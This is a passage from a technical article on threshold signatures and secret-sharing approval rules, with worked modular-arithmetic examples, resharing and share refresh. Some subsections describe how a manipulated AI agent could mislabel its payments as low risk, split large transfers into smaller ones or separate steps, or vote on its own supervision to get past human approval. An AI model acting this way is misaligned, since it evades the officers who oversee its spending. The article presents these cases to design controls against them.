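That estimate will be rough at first. If an officer approves four out of twenty planted payments, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. At one test a week, twenty tests take almost five months. The company can learn faster by pooling the results of several officers, although this may hide one who approves everything.

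Sending the same test to several officers also shows how often they make the same mistakes. If two officers each wrongly approve 20% of the tests and decide independently, both should approve about 4 tests in 100. If they share a judgement half the time and otherwise decide independently, both should approve about 12 in 100. A company that finds a rate near 12 would probably gain more from giving the officers different sources of information than from adding a third officer who sees the same screen.

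There is less evidence that any of this improves review. Zhao and colleagues found reports that training combined with reminders, continuing feedback and barcode-supported audits improved nurses' adherence to double-checking. But the evaluations were few and inconsistent, and a nurse can follow the procedure more often without catching more errors.

If enough officers approve a planted test payment, they produce a genuine threshold signature, and the bank cannot tell that the payment was a test. The company should therefore block test payments before they reach the bank, or make them out to an account it owns.

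## How can the rule require particular roles and not only a number?

A k-of-n rule treats all approvers alike. Suppose an agent proposes changes to the software that controls a company's warehouse robots. The company has two safety officers, O1 and O2, and two engineers, E1 and E2, and it wants one of each to approve every change. A 2-of-4 rule would accept any such pair, but it would also let the two engineers approve a change without a safety officer.

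The company can state the rule exactly by listing the groups that may act. Cryptographers call this list an access structure. Tassa and Dyn (2009), in *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation*, require it to be monotone, which means that adding people to an authorised group never makes it unauthorised. The company therefore needs to list only the smallest groups, which here are O1+E1, O1+E2, O2+E1 and O2+E2.

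Secret sharing can enforce only monotone rules, because a larger group can always leave an extra member's share unused. It cannot enforce "any two engineers, unless a safety officer objects", because the engineers don't need the objecting officer's share. To give O1 a veto through the shares, the company has to make O1's share necessary for every change, which means no change can be approved while O1 is on holiday.

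### Why weights are not enough

Shamir suggested giving senior people more shares, which gives their approval more weight. If the threshold is three shares and the treasurer holds two while everyone else holds one, the treasurer can act with one colleague, but any three colleagues can also act without the treasurer.

No choice of weights can express "one safety officer and one engineer". Suppose suitable weights existed, with a threshold of t:

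- O1 and E1 may act, so their weights add up to at least t. The same is true of O2 and E2, so all four weights add up to at least 2t.
- O1 and O2 may not act as a pair, so their weights add up to less than t. The same is true of E1 and E2, so all four weights add up to less than 2t.

These two statements contradict each other, so no such weights exist.

In *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*, Tassa (2007) considers a bank that requires three employees to sign a transfer, at least one of them a department manager. If the bank has two managers and four other employees, the same argument shows that weights cannot express this rule. Each manager can approve a transfer with a different pair of the other employees, but neither the two managers nor the four other employees can approve one on their own.

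### Building a rule from its parts

Suppose the company hires a third engineer and now wants approval from one of the two safety officers and two of the three engineers. The key that signs software changes is 5, and all arithmetic is again modulo 17. The dealer takes three steps:

1. Draw a random number, 9, and subtract it from the key. This leaves 13, so the key is 9 + 13.
2. Give 9 to both officers.
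3. Share 13 among the engineers with the polynomial g(x) = 13 + 2x. Their shares are 15, 0 and 2.

Engineers 1 and 3 have the Lagrange coefficients 10 and 8. They calculate 10 × 15 + 8 × 2 = 166, which is 13 modulo 17. Either officer can then add 9 to get 22, which is 5 modulo 17.

All three engineers together can recover the 13, but without the random 9 they learn nothing about the key. Both officers working with one engineer also learn nothing about the key, because recovering the 13 takes two engineers.

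The officers and engineers can also sign without assembling the key, because the key is still a weighted sum of their shares: 5 = 1 × 9 + 10 × 15 + 8 × 2, modulo 17. In a Schnorr signature with the challenge 4, the officer contributes 2 and the engineers contribute 5 and 13, before they add their nonces. The sum is 20, or 3 modulo 17, which equals the challenge times the key, 4 × 5. In the earlier BLS example, where h was 72, the officer sends 72⁹ = 81 and the engineers send 100 and 34, all modulo 103. These combine to 81 × 100¹⁰ × 34⁸ = 8, the same signature as before.

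Requiring particular roles changes the signing software but not the verifier. CFRG's specification of FROST describes how to calculate the coefficients for a single polynomial, and the security proofs described earlier are for k-of-n rules. A company that built roles into FROST would need a separate security analysis.

In this way, the dealer can build any rule that combines "and", "or" and "k of n". For "and", the dealer splits a number into random parts that add up to it. For "or", the dealer gives each side a copy of the number, and for "k of n", the dealer uses Shamir's scheme.

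Rules that set a minimum for each group are called compartmented. Tassa and Dyn also describe a version with maximums, for example four approvals, counting at most two from any one department. Extra approvals from a department do no harm, so this rule is monotone too. Minimums protect a small department from being left out, and maximums prevent a large one from dominating. If there are three departments, two people from each of two departments can act under the rule with maximums, but not under a rule that requires four approvals with at least one from each department.

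An access structure also determines which groups can block a change. In the warehouse example, a change fails if both officers refuse or if any two engineers do. The list of blocking groups is called the dual of the access structure. A company should write out this list too, because it shows which absences would stop the work.

### Giving junior holders less information

Tassa found a way to require a manager's share while giving every employee only one number. The dealer uses a single polynomial, as in Shamir's scheme. Managers receive values of the polynomial, and junior employees receive values of its derivative, the slope of the curve at each point. For example, the derivative of a + bx + cx² is b + 2cx. The secret is the constant a, which does not appear in the derivative, so junior employees cannot recover it however many of them combine their shares.

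For the bank's rule, the dealer can use the earlier polynomial f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x², whose derivative is 3 + 4x:

| Holder | Position | Receives | Share modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1 | f(1) | 10 |
| Manager | 2 | f(2) | 2 |
| Employee | 3 | 3 + 4 × 3 | 15 |
| Employee | 4 | 3 + 4 × 4 | 2 |
| Employee | 5 | 3 + 4 × 5 | 6 |

Any two employees can work out the line 3 + 4x, so they know that the polynomial is the secret plus 3x + 2x². The manager at position 2 calculates 3 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 14 and subtracts it from the manager's share, which is also 2. The secret is therefore −12, which is 5 modulo 17.

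The dealer has to choose the positions carefully. Suppose an employee sat at position 1 and received 3 + 4 = 7. The manager at position 2, whose share is 2, could subtract twice the employee's number from it and get −12, which is 5 modulo 17. The two of them would then have recovered the key, 5, without a third person. This happens with every polynomial of this form, because the terms with b and c cancel out.

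*MULTISS* (2025), a design for long-term confidential storage, summarises Tassa's scheme with the managers and the employees both numbered from 1. Following that summary literally for a three-person rule would create this weakness. Tassa proves that positions assigned in order of rank are safe if the prime is large enough, and that random positions are almost certain to be safe.

Other hierarchies let senior people replace junior ones but don't require a senior person to take part. Tassa describes an earlier example in which two vice presidents, three senior tellers, or one vice president with two tellers may authorise a transfer. Researchers are still developing both kinds. *Asymptotically Ideal Conjunctive Hierarchical Secret Sharing Scheme Based on CRT* (2026) covers rules that require every level's minimum to be met, and *Asymptotically ideal Disjunctive Hierarchical Secret Sharing Scheme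 with an Explicit Construction* (2026) covers rules that require only one level's minimum to be met.

### Any monotone rule is possible, at a price

In the 1980s, Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed that secret sharing can enforce every monotone access structure with perfect secrecy. One simple method is to list all the smallest authorised groups and, for each group, separately split the key into random numbers that add up to the key. Each holder stores one number for every group they belong to.

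This quickly becomes impractical. Under a 3-of-5 rule, each holder would store six numbers instead of one. Shamir's eleven scientists would store 252 each, as many as the padlock keys that secret sharing was meant to replace. Under a 10-of-20 rule, each holder would store 92,378.

Most rules a company would want have enough structure to avoid this. The bank's rule combines "one of the managers" with "three of all the employees", so building it from parts would give each manager two numbers and everyone else one. Tassa's scheme saves each manager one number, typically 32 bytes. That saving hardly matters for a handful of approvers, so building the rule from parts seems the better choice. Building from parts also works with any positions that would suit Shamir's scheme.

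### Roles in the shares or roles at the verifier

If each approver signs separately, the verifier can look up each approver's role and apply the rule in code. The verifier does not have to belong to the company. Algithami points to ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard that separates the right to authorise a transaction from ownership of a key. Wallets built on it can enforce their own access rules on a public blockchain.

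| | Roles built into the shares | Roles checked by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Privacy** | Outsiders see one signature and learn neither the rule nor the signers' roles | The verifier sees who signed and in which role |
| **Changing the rule** | Holders need new shares, and the old ones must stop working | Someone edits the policy, which an intruder might also manage to do |
| **Accountability** | A valid signature shows that an authorised group's shares took part, if the dealer divided the key properly, but not which group | The signatures identify the keys, and a directory links them to people and roles |
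| **Possible rules** | Only monotone ones | Also objections, deadlines and limits that depend on the action |

Building roles into the shares can hide who approved a decision, even from colleagues. In the BLS example, both safety officers hold the number 9, so each would send 81. The workflow service cannot identify from that number which of them approved.

Someone who is both a safety officer and an engineer would hold a share for each role and could fill two places. The mathematics of the shares cannot prevent this, but a verifier can, by checking that a different person fills each place, as described earlier.

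A company that runs its own verifier will usually find it easier to check roles there. Shares are better suited to a requirement that rarely changes and that no administrator should be able to remove, such as requiring at least one safety officer. A company can also use both, with shares enforcing that minimum and the verifier checking the other role requirements.

### When one signature is mandatory

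Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a standard for settling payments that involve AI agents. Some tasks require a user to hand over money before anyone can check the result. If an AI assistant acts for the user, three parties can sign the release of the money: the assistant (A), the human user (H) and an underwriter (U), who insures the user against loss. The rule is

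A ∧ (U ∨ H),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The assistant must sign, together with either the underwriter or the human. The paper calls this a 2-of-3 rule with a mandatory signer. Weights can express it: the assistant gets 2, the other two get 1 each, and the threshold is 3.

The AI is the mandatory signer here, so it can block a release that both the human and the underwriter want. But if the underwriter has signed, the human cannot block a release by withholding a signature.

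However, the standard's second condition does involve the human. Either the underwriter must have approved the cover and the human must have paid the premium, or the human must have signed an override that accepts the full risk. In the paper's example, a user called Andy asks his assistant to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. After he pays a 20-cent premium, the assistant and the underwriter can release the $10 without his signature.

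Andy's payment refers to a specific signed agreement, so it is some evidence that he consented. But his assistant can negotiate that agreement, and in the example the service fee rises from the 50 cents he specified to $2. Whether paying the premium counts as approving the exchange depends on what Andy saw when he paid.

A company that wants human approval for every release could use H ∧ (A ∨ U) instead. With a key of 5, the dealer would give the human 9 and the assistant and the underwriter 13 each.

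### Are the roles independent?

A rule that requires a safety officer and two engineers loses its purpose if one administrator can reset all their credentials. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, propose a way to find such problems. They group everything under common control into a single "trust domain", whether that control comes through administration, software updates, key ownership or account recovery. They then list every way the action could happen, including through updates and account recovery, and the set of domains each one requires. Finally, they remove any set that contains a smaller one, which leaves the smallest groups that can act in practice.

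This gives the company a second access structure to compare with the one it intended. In one of the paper's examples, a payment needs two of three approvers. If one service can recover all three approvers' credentials, it can supply both approvals alone. In the warehouse, a help desk that could reset only the engineers' credentials could act with one safety officer, and the company would have a two-party rule without noticing.

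Even when the roles are built into the shares, one system may install updates on every approver's phone, or one backup account may hold all the shares.

Wu and colleagues also apply their method to a hardware signing system made by their employer, Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology. In their model, a signature normally requires five domains:

- a Linux computer that sends the command
- a user who signs it
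- an online service that also signs it
- a module that checks both signatures
- a secure module that holds the key and produces the final signature

The checking module uses stored certificates to decide which public keys to trust. According to the paper, the Linux computer can replace these certificates, and the authors found no separate approval step to prevent this. Whoever controls that computer can therefore install certificates for their own keys and sign in place of both the user and the online service. The requirement falls from five domains to three: the Linux computer and the two modules.

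Neither of the two outside approvals remains, although "three domains" still sounds like joint control. The checking module applies its rule mechanically, and the Linux computer can now supply everything the rule requires.

The finding applies to a model based on source code the authors inspected, and does not show how devices in use behave. All three authors work for Havenlon, which also funded the research. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, the source material is not public, and the authors do not claim that anyone has independently reproduced the analysis. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own design, so these limits cast more doubt on the paper's favourable findings than on this one.

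To avoid the same weakness, a company can require an authorised group's approval to replace a key or change the list of roles. In the warehouse, O2 and two engineers would then have to approve replacing O1's key. Those three could already approve any software change, so replacing the key would give them no new power over the robots.

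## How can the number of required approvals change?

The rules so far require the same number of approvals for every action. But a company may not want three people to approve a $40 refund, and its five officers may change by next year. People use the phrase "dynamic threshold" for both problems, although they need different tools. In the first, k depends on the action, so the refund needs one approval and the $2.4 million wire needs three. In the second, the company keeps its signing key but permanently changes k or n, for example because an officer has left.

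### A different k for each action

Suppose the company has five officers and wants this rule:

| Payment | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | 1 |
| Up to $100,000 | 2 |
| Above $100,000 | 3 |

With separate signatures, the verifier can look up the amount in this table and count the signatures. This design is the easiest to build and adjust, but also the easiest to subvert, because the required numbers are again only settings.

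A threshold key has its k built in, so the company would need a different key for each row. If the officers held both 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 shares of the same key, any two of them could sign everything. The bank also has to know which payments each key can authorize. The company can avoid giving the bank a table by attaching each key to its own account. For instance, the key that one officer can use alone controls an account holding $10,000, and refilling that account takes a payment signed with the 3-of-5 key. The balance then caps what one careless officer can lose between refills.

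Five officers can easily manage three keys, but separate keys become a serious burden in large networks with many groups of signers. *Threshold Signatures in the Multiverse*, by Baird, Garg and colleagues, describes networks of computers that sign outside data, such as exchange rates, for programs on blockchains. Each customer may want its own group of signers and its own threshold. With one key per group, 20 groups averaging 500 active signers each would produce 0.46 megabytes of partial signatures for every message.

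### One set of keys for several thresholds

In the scheme by Baird and colleagues, each signer has a single key and signs each message once, whatever groups the signer belongs to. If three officers choose their keys independently, the keys act as three points on a curve of the form a + bx + cx², and the group's key is the value of that curve at 0. All three officers must sign unless the group publishes a fourth point on the curve. Any two officers can then combine their contributions with that point, which changes the rule to 2-of-3.

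Publishing such points openly would be dangerous because each one is an equation about the officers' keys, and officers who belong to several groups would reveal one equation per group. Baird and colleagues show that two dishonest members of two overlapping groups could solve for both honest members' keys. Their scheme therefore uses the extra points only as exponents, which a verifier can check but nobody can feasibly solve. With 2,000 signers and 100 groups, combining a signature takes less than 0.7 seconds, and the signature is 192 bytes long.

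Das, Camacho and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold Signatures from Inner Product Argument*, do without a fixed threshold altogether. Every signer has an ordinary BLS key and a weight. A coordinator combines the signatures it has received and writes a list with a 1 for everyone who signed and a 0 for everyone else. It then attaches a short proof of three facts:

- The combined signature fits the public keys marked with a 1.
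- The marked weights add up to at least the number claimed.
- The list contains only ones and zeros.

Without the last fact, the coordinator could write a 3 beside one officer, cube that officer's signature and present it as three approvals. The verifier compares the proven number of approvals with the required number, so the company can use the same keys for every row of its table.

The signature is 536 bytes and takes about 8 milliseconds to check, however many people sign. That is impressive for the 4,096 signers in the paper's tests, but it would save the company no space, since three separate Ed25519 signatures are only 192 bytes in total.

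In *Commit-and-Prove System for Vectors and Applications to Threshold Signing*, Lehmann and Özbay (2025) found a flaw in the security proof by Das and colleagues. The flaw does not show that the scheme can be broken, and they prove a closely related version secure, but only under a new mathematical assumption. In *hinTS*, Garg, Jain and colleagues offer a similar scheme that also lets users choose thresholds after setup. According to Lehmann and Özbay, its proof is direct but relies on an idealised model of what attackers can compute.

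These schemes can prove how many people signed, but not how many should have. Under the scheme by Baird and colleagues, two officers' signatures on the $2.4 million payment already make a valid signature for the 2-of-5 group, because partial signatures count in every group. The payment is safe only if the verifier accepts only signatures that match the 3-of-5 group's key. The company therefore still needs something like the table, and someone has to protect it.

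*Dynamic Threshold Public-Key Encryption*, by Delerablée and Pointcheval, applies the idea to reading messages instead of signing them. The sender chooses who may open an encrypted message and how many of them must take part. The scheme does this by padding the group with dummy members who have no private keys. Suppose the system allows groups of up to ten, and the sender picks five officers and a threshold of 3. The sender adds seven dummies, making twelve members. Public information can stand in for any nine of them, so three officers must supply the rest. With six dummies, two officers would be enough.

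A company could use this for sealed records that need different numbers of people to open them. The company would have to trust the issuer, whose master key can generate every officer's private key. The security proof covers only attackers who choose their target group and their victims before the system starts.

### Who decides how risky an action is?

If the agent encrypts those records itself, it also decides how many people must agree to open them. The same problem arises when an agent labels its own payment "routine refund, low risk", because the label determines how many people must approve the payment. A manipulated agent will choose the label that requires the fewest approvals.

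The verifier should therefore work out k from facts in the payment record that the executor will enforce, such as the amount and the receiving account. If it does not recognise the type of action, it should apply the highest k. An agent's own assessment can still be useful for requesting more approvals than the table requires, which does no harm beyond taking up the officers' time.

Hua and colleagues assign the assessment to an underwriter, who is separate from the acting agent and has money at stake. The safeguards in their standard depend on whether the user must hand over money or authority before anyone can check the result. If not, holding back the agent's fee until it delivers is enough. If so, the underwriter must approve the cover, and may also demand collateral from the agent's provider. This test suits a verifier because it concerns what the action puts at risk, not what the agent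 intends. But an underwriter prices the losses it would have to pay for, and these may not include harm to anyone who isn't a party to the contract.

### Large actions disguised as small ones

Even if each payment is classified honestly, the agent can avoid a higher approval requirement by dividing $2.4 million into 240 payments of $10,000, each of which needs one approval.

To prevent this, the verifier can apply the table to the proposed payment plus everything the agent has sent in the past 24 hours. Suppose the agent proposes a series of $9,000 payments within 24 hours. The first needs one approval. The second brings the total to $18,000 and needs two. Each payment through the eleventh also needs two, since the total is then $99,000. The twelfth brings the total to $108,000 and needs three.

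If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent can send $99,000 just before and $99,000 just after, so the limit should cover the 24 hours before each payment. An agent that stayed at $99,000 a day could still move the whole sum in 25 days, so a monthly limit is needed too. A limit per recipient fails if the agent can invent recipients. If the verifier checks the total only when a request arrives, the agent can submit all 240 requests at once, and each will look like the first of the day, so the verifier has to check again when each payment is executed.

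All this requires the verifier to keep a record of earlier payments. A bank that only checks whether a threshold signature is valid treats each payment separately. The small account described above has an advantage because its balance is already a running total.

An agent can divide a transaction into separate steps as well as smaller amounts. For example, it might change a supplier's account number on Monday, which moves no money, and pay the supplier's usual invoice on Thursday. Neither step looks unusual, so the company should treat the change of account number as the risky action.

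### Lowering k in an emergency

Because finding more approvers takes time, a company may be tempted to require three approvals normally but only one in an emergency. An attacker could then declare an emergency to avoid the stricter rule. If the agent or the workflow service can declare one, every decision effectively needs only one approval.

In an emergency, someone usually has to stop something, by freezing an account or cutting off an agent. One officer can safely have that power if restarting requires approval from three. The officer could misuse it to hold up payments, but the others can undo the damage. This reasoning doesn't extend to sending money faster, which few emergencies require.

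If the company does need a lower k for an irreversible action, it should write down the conditions in advance, limit the amount and notify every officer at once. Hua and colleagues provide for an optional "override signer", who must be the human user and can authorise exceptional steps under conditions the policy defines.

Such exceptions are awkward with threshold keys because nobody can lower the k of an existing key at short notice if the necessary holders are missing. The company would have to create an emergency key beforehand. That key would work at any time, so only the verifier's rules could limit it to emergencies.

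### Changing the rule for an existing key

When officers join or leave, the company can reshare the private key, which means dividing the same key into new shares. If it created a new key instead, it would have to replace the public key at the bank and everywhere else that relies on it, which *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Threshold Sharing Schemes* gives as a reason for resharing.

Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, showed how to do this without assembling the key. The holders proceed in three steps:

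1. Enough old holders to satisfy the old rule each treat their own share as a secret and divide it among the new holders, using the new threshold.
2. Each new holder combines the pieces received into one new share, using the old holders' Lagrange coefficients.
3. The old holders erase their shares and the pieces, since old shares that survive still work together.

Suppose the company wants to move from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3. The key is 5, the old polynomial is f(x) = 5 + 3x, and the shares modulo 17 are 8, 11 and 14. Holders 1 and 2 carry out the change. Their Lagrange coefficients are 2 and −1, so their weighted shares are 2 × 8 = 16 and −11, which is 6. These add up to 22, or 5. (Desmedt and Jajodia apply the coefficients in step 2. Applying them first gives the same result and shorter sums.)

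A 3-of-3 rule needs polynomials with an x² term. Holder 1 draws 16 + x + 2x², and holder 2 draws 6 + 2x + x²:

| New holder | Piece from holder 1 | Piece from holder 2 | New share modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The new shares lie on the sum of the two polynomials, 5 + 3x + 3x². With the coefficients 3, −3 and 1 from earlier, they give 33 − 18 + 7 = 22, which is again 5 modulo 17. Holder 3 did not have to help with the change, and the bank's public key is still 14.

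Desmedt and Jajodia's method can also switch between many rules built from "and", "or" and "k of n". For example, a company could replace 2-of-3 approval with "one safety officer and two engineers" and keep the same public key. RSA keys are again less convenient because their shares get longer with every resharing.

A dishonest old holder can make the new shares give the wrong key. Suppose holder 2 divides 7 instead of 6, using 7 + 2x + x². The pieces are consistent with one another, so they pass Feldman's test, but the new shares become 12, 7 and 8 and give the wrong key, 6. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution* adds a check that the old holders' commitments combine to a commitment to the original key, which for a signing key is the public key. Honest holders' commitments would be 8¹⁶ = 13 and 8⁶ = 9, whose product is 14 modulo 103, the correct value. With 8⁷ = 72 in place of 9, the product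 is 9, so the new holders stop.

However, the new holders may not know who cheated, and may have to try another group of old holders. If two of five holders cheat under a 3-of-5 rule, only one of the ten possible groups is entirely honest, so up to nine attempts could fail. Retrying is practical with five officers but not with a hundred.

### How CHURP handles changing groups

*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a protocol for large groups whose members come and go. It divides time into epochs of, say, a day. Each epoch begins with a handoff, in which the old group passes the key to the new one and every share changes.

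The handoff is dangerous because an attacker may have accomplices in both the old and new groups. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019), a blog post explaining the protocol, gives an example with a 3-of-5 rule. If departing members gave their shares to their successors, an attacker who controlled two old members and two new ones could obtain three different shares, enough to recover the key.

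CHURP avoids this by temporarily raising the threshold. The key is the value of a polynomial with two variables, x and y, at the point where both are 0. The highest power is k − 1 for x and 2(k − 1) for y, and each holder has a curve instead of a single number. Depending on which variable the holders fix, it takes either k or 2k − 1 of these curves to recover the key. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the handoff works like this:

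1. The old holders send the new ones points from which they build shares of the weaker kind. It would take five to recover the key, and the attacker has at most four.
2. The new holders jointly create a random polynomial whose value at the origin is 0 and add it to the existing one. Every share changes, but the key does not.
3. The new holders exchange points to obtain shares of the stronger kind, and three are enough again. They delete the temporary shares, and the old holders delete theirs.

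To raise k, the new group adds a random polynomial with higher powers in step 2. To lower it, the old group creates shares for made-up members and publishes them, much like the published point that lowered the threshold in the earlier example.

CHURP does not choose the new members, and the groups must agree on any new k outside the protocol. They also need a shared bulletin board, such as a blockchain, where everyone sees the same posts within a known time. If even one message on the fast route is faulty, the protocol switches to a slower route that uses only the board and can identify and expel cheaters.

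CHURP also assumes that an attacker who holds k − 1 shares controls fewer than half of each group. That rules out the change to 3-of-3 above, where two of the three holders could be corrupt. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) addresses changing groups in which most members may be corrupt. CHURP also needs enough old members to stay for the handoff. If a fifth of them might leave early, a group with k = 3 needs at least six members.

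Maram and colleagues tested the fast route on up to about a thousand rented cloud computers. A handoff among 100 members took 2.9 seconds within one region and 4.5 seconds across several continents. With 1,001 members in one region, it took about three minutes. A group of about 100 exchanged 2.3 megabytes, compared with 5.3 gigabytes for the best earlier scheme. But the membership stayed the same throughout these tests, nobody cheated, and one trusted computer stood in for the blockchain. The tests therefore show that ordinary handoffs take little time and data, but they provide little evidence about handoffs under attack. The CHURP code repository carries a warning that the software is a research prototype not meant for deployment.

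For a company with five officers, plain resharing with the added check would be enough, provided that all the new holders use pieces from the same group of old holders.

### Who should approve a change of the rule?

Suppose payments above $100,000 need approval from three officers, but any two can edit the verifier's table of required approvals. Two officers who want to send $2.4 million can change the 3 to a 2, make the payment and restore the 3. In effect, any two officers can make any payment. A change to the rule therefore needs at least as many approvals, from the same roles, as the most demanding action it could make easier.

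The mathematics of a threshold key ensures that changing the number of required approvals takes at least as many holders as using the key. Any three holders of a 3-of-5 key can reshare it under a 1-of-5 rule, and nobody can stop them, but those three could have rebuilt the key together anyway. Two holders can't reshare the key or rebuild it.

Changing the approval rule should arguably require more approvals than making a payment, because a bad rule affects every later payment. The company might require four of five officers to approve changes, including changes to that requirement. Requiring all five would be a mistake, because one lost phone would then make it impossible to replace the phone's owner. With a threshold key, the verifier or the officers' devices must enforce the fourth approval, since three holders who conspire can reshare the key on their own.

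Changes that make the rule stricter need the same approval. If one officer could raise a 2-of-3 rule to 3-of-3, that officer would gain a veto over every payment. The approval requirement should also cover the amounts in the table, the length of the time window and the list of trusted recipients. Raising the one-approval limit from $10,000 to $10 million has the same effect as lowering k.

Approvals by programs should not count towards changing the number of required approvals. Otherwise, an agent that held one of the five keys could vote on its own supervision.

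The officers also have to see what they are changing, which the Bybit signers did not. Thieves could exploit resharing in a similar way. If a compromised workflow service sent the devices of holders 1 and 2 a new threshold of 1, the devices would draw polynomials with no x term and send the plain numbers 16 and 6 to every new holder. Anyone who received both could add them to get the key. Each device should therefore show the new threshold and the names of the new holders, and send nothing until its owner has approved both.

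## What happens to shares that are out of date or revoked?

When the company replaces its officers' shares, old ones may survive on a phone, in a backup or with someone who has left. A share is stale if it comes from an earlier epoch, a numbered period during which one set of shares is current. If the treasurer's phone was off when the other officers replaced their shares, the treasurer holds a stale share but still has the right to approve payments. A share is revoked if its holder has lost that right. If the company dismissed the controller this morning, the controller's share is revoked, but it still works with two colleagues' shares until the company replaces everyone's shares.

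### Why replace shares when nobody has left?

Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief needs three shares but can copy them from different holders months apart. Cryptographers call an attacker who moves from holder to holder like this a mobile adversary.

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed that the holders regularly refresh their shares, replacing them all without changing the key. If a secret has to last five years, refreshing the shares every week gives a thief one week, instead of five years, to break into enough devices.

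Suppose that each month, each of the five phones has a 1% chance of being broken into, independently of the others, and that no break-in lasts into the next month. If the officers never refresh their shares, a thief has about a 41% chance of copying at least three of them over five years. If the officers refresh their shares every month, the thief must copy three in the same month, and the chance of that within five years is about 0.06%.

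A thief who still has access to a phone during the refresh also gets its new share. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count that device as compromised in both epochs, and assume that someone can expel intruders, for example by rebooting the device. Like CHURP, their method assumes that the thief controls fewer than half the holders in any epoch, so it does not suit a 3-of-3 rule.

### How a refresh works

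A refresh has three steps:

1. Each holder draws a random polynomial whose value at 0 is 0.
2. Each holder sends every other holder the polynomial's value at that holder's position.
3. Each holder adds the values from all the polynomials to their share, then erases the old share and the values.

Suppose the officers' polynomials add up to 4x + x²:

| Holder | Old share | Value to add | New share modulo 17 |
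|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 13 |

The new shares lie on the curve 5 + 7x + 3x². Holders 1, 2 and 3 calculate 3 × 15 − 3 × 14 + 2 = 5, so the key is unchanged. If holder 1 uses the old share, 10, with the others' new shares, the result is 30 − 42 + 2 = −10, or 7 modulo 17, which is the wrong key.

A thief who copied the old shares of holders 1 and 2 and the new shares of holders 3 and 4 still knows nothing about the key, because for each of the seventeen possible keys, exactly one curve fits the two old shares and exactly one fits the two new ones.

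A dishonest holder could change the key by drawing a polynomial whose value at 0 is not 0. Feldman's commitments prevent this. Modulo 103, the commitments to the coefficients 4 and 1 are 8⁴ = 79 and 8¹ = 8. Multiplying the old commitments, 100 and 64, by these gives 72 and 100, which are the commitments to the new coefficients, 7 and 3. The commitment to the key is still 14, so the bank's public key stays the same.

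If a value fails the check, its recipient publicly accuses the sender. The sender must then reveal the value and prove that it matches the encrypted message. This shows everyone who cheated, and if it was the sender, the group leaves out the sender's polynomial.

### Holders who miss a refresh

Herzberg and colleagues assume that all holders share a clock and receive every broadcast, but an officer's phone may be off during a refresh. To help a holder who missed the refresh, the other holders send their shares hidden with random polynomials whose value is 0 at that holder's position. If they sent the shares unhidden, that holder could recover the key.

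Suppose holder 4 missed the refresh and still has the old share, 15. Holders 1, 2 and 3 draw polynomials that add up to 13 + 10x + 2x², which is 0 modulo 17 at position 4. Each of them adds the value of this sum at their own position (8, 7 and 10) to their new share and sends holder 4 the result (6, 4 and 12). The Lagrange coefficients for position 4 are 1, −3 and 3, so holder 4 calculates 6 − 12 + 36 = 30, which is 13 modulo 17, the missing share. The same method can give a share to a replacement phone.

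An attacker may also delay messages. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a refresh protocol that does not depend on timing, so it withstands some attacks that would stop a timing-dependent protocol. *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees for networks with such delays. Agreement means that honest holders never accept incompatible shares, and completion means that if one honest holder accepts a result, all of them eventually receive it. The paper is about dividing a secret for the first time, but a refresh needs the same guarantees.

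### When only half the group switches

Some cryptocurrency wallets lacked a safe way to switch to new shares. In *Attacking Threshold Wallets*, Aumasson and Shlomovits (2021) describe a flaw they call "Forget and Forgive". The software overwrote a holder's old share if all the values the holder received were valid, but stopped and kept the old share if any value was invalid. A dishonest holder could therefore leave some colleagues with new shares and others with old ones by sending valid values to some and invalid values to the rest.

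In the toy refresh, holder 5 could make holders 1 and 2 switch while holders 3 and 4 kept their old shares. Neither pair would have the three matching shares needed to recover the key. If holders 1, 2 and 3 combined their shares, they would get 45 − 42 + 15 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. Holder 5, with both an old and a new share, could supply either pair's third share and demand a ransom for it.

A single dishonest holder can carry out this attack, and in some cases so can an attacker who can only corrupt selected messages on the network. The money is then locked, or lost if nobody backed up the key. *Attacks to deployed threshold signatures* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2020) describes the affected software as production code.

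The developers added a final round in which the holders confirm success to one another, and no holder saves a new share until all the confirmations arrive. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) describes how this can fail. Four holders with a threshold of three add a fifth, who is dishonest. The newcomer confirms success to two holders and reports failure to the other two, which splits the group again. The fix needs a channel that guarantees everyone receives the same message, and Kudelski Security warns that without one, the extra round may make matters worse.

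The officers could protect themselves by keeping both their old and new shares until they have compared signed confirmations from everyone. Two contradictory confirmations from one holder would show who cheated. In *Pivot*, Sharma and Srivastava (2026) describe a similar order for servers that jointly compute a function with a secret key. The servers agree on a certificate for the next epoch, switch to the new shares, and only then erase the old ones. Every request names one certificate, so no server can mix old and new shares in a successful calculation.

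A faulty refresh can also leak the key. Shlomovits and Aumasson (2020), in *Multiple Bugs in Multi-Party Computation*, describe a two-party wallet that used a weaker proof during each refresh because it took less computation. A dishonest party could submit a wrong value, see whether the next signature succeeded, and repeat this to learn more about the secret.

### Old shares still work together

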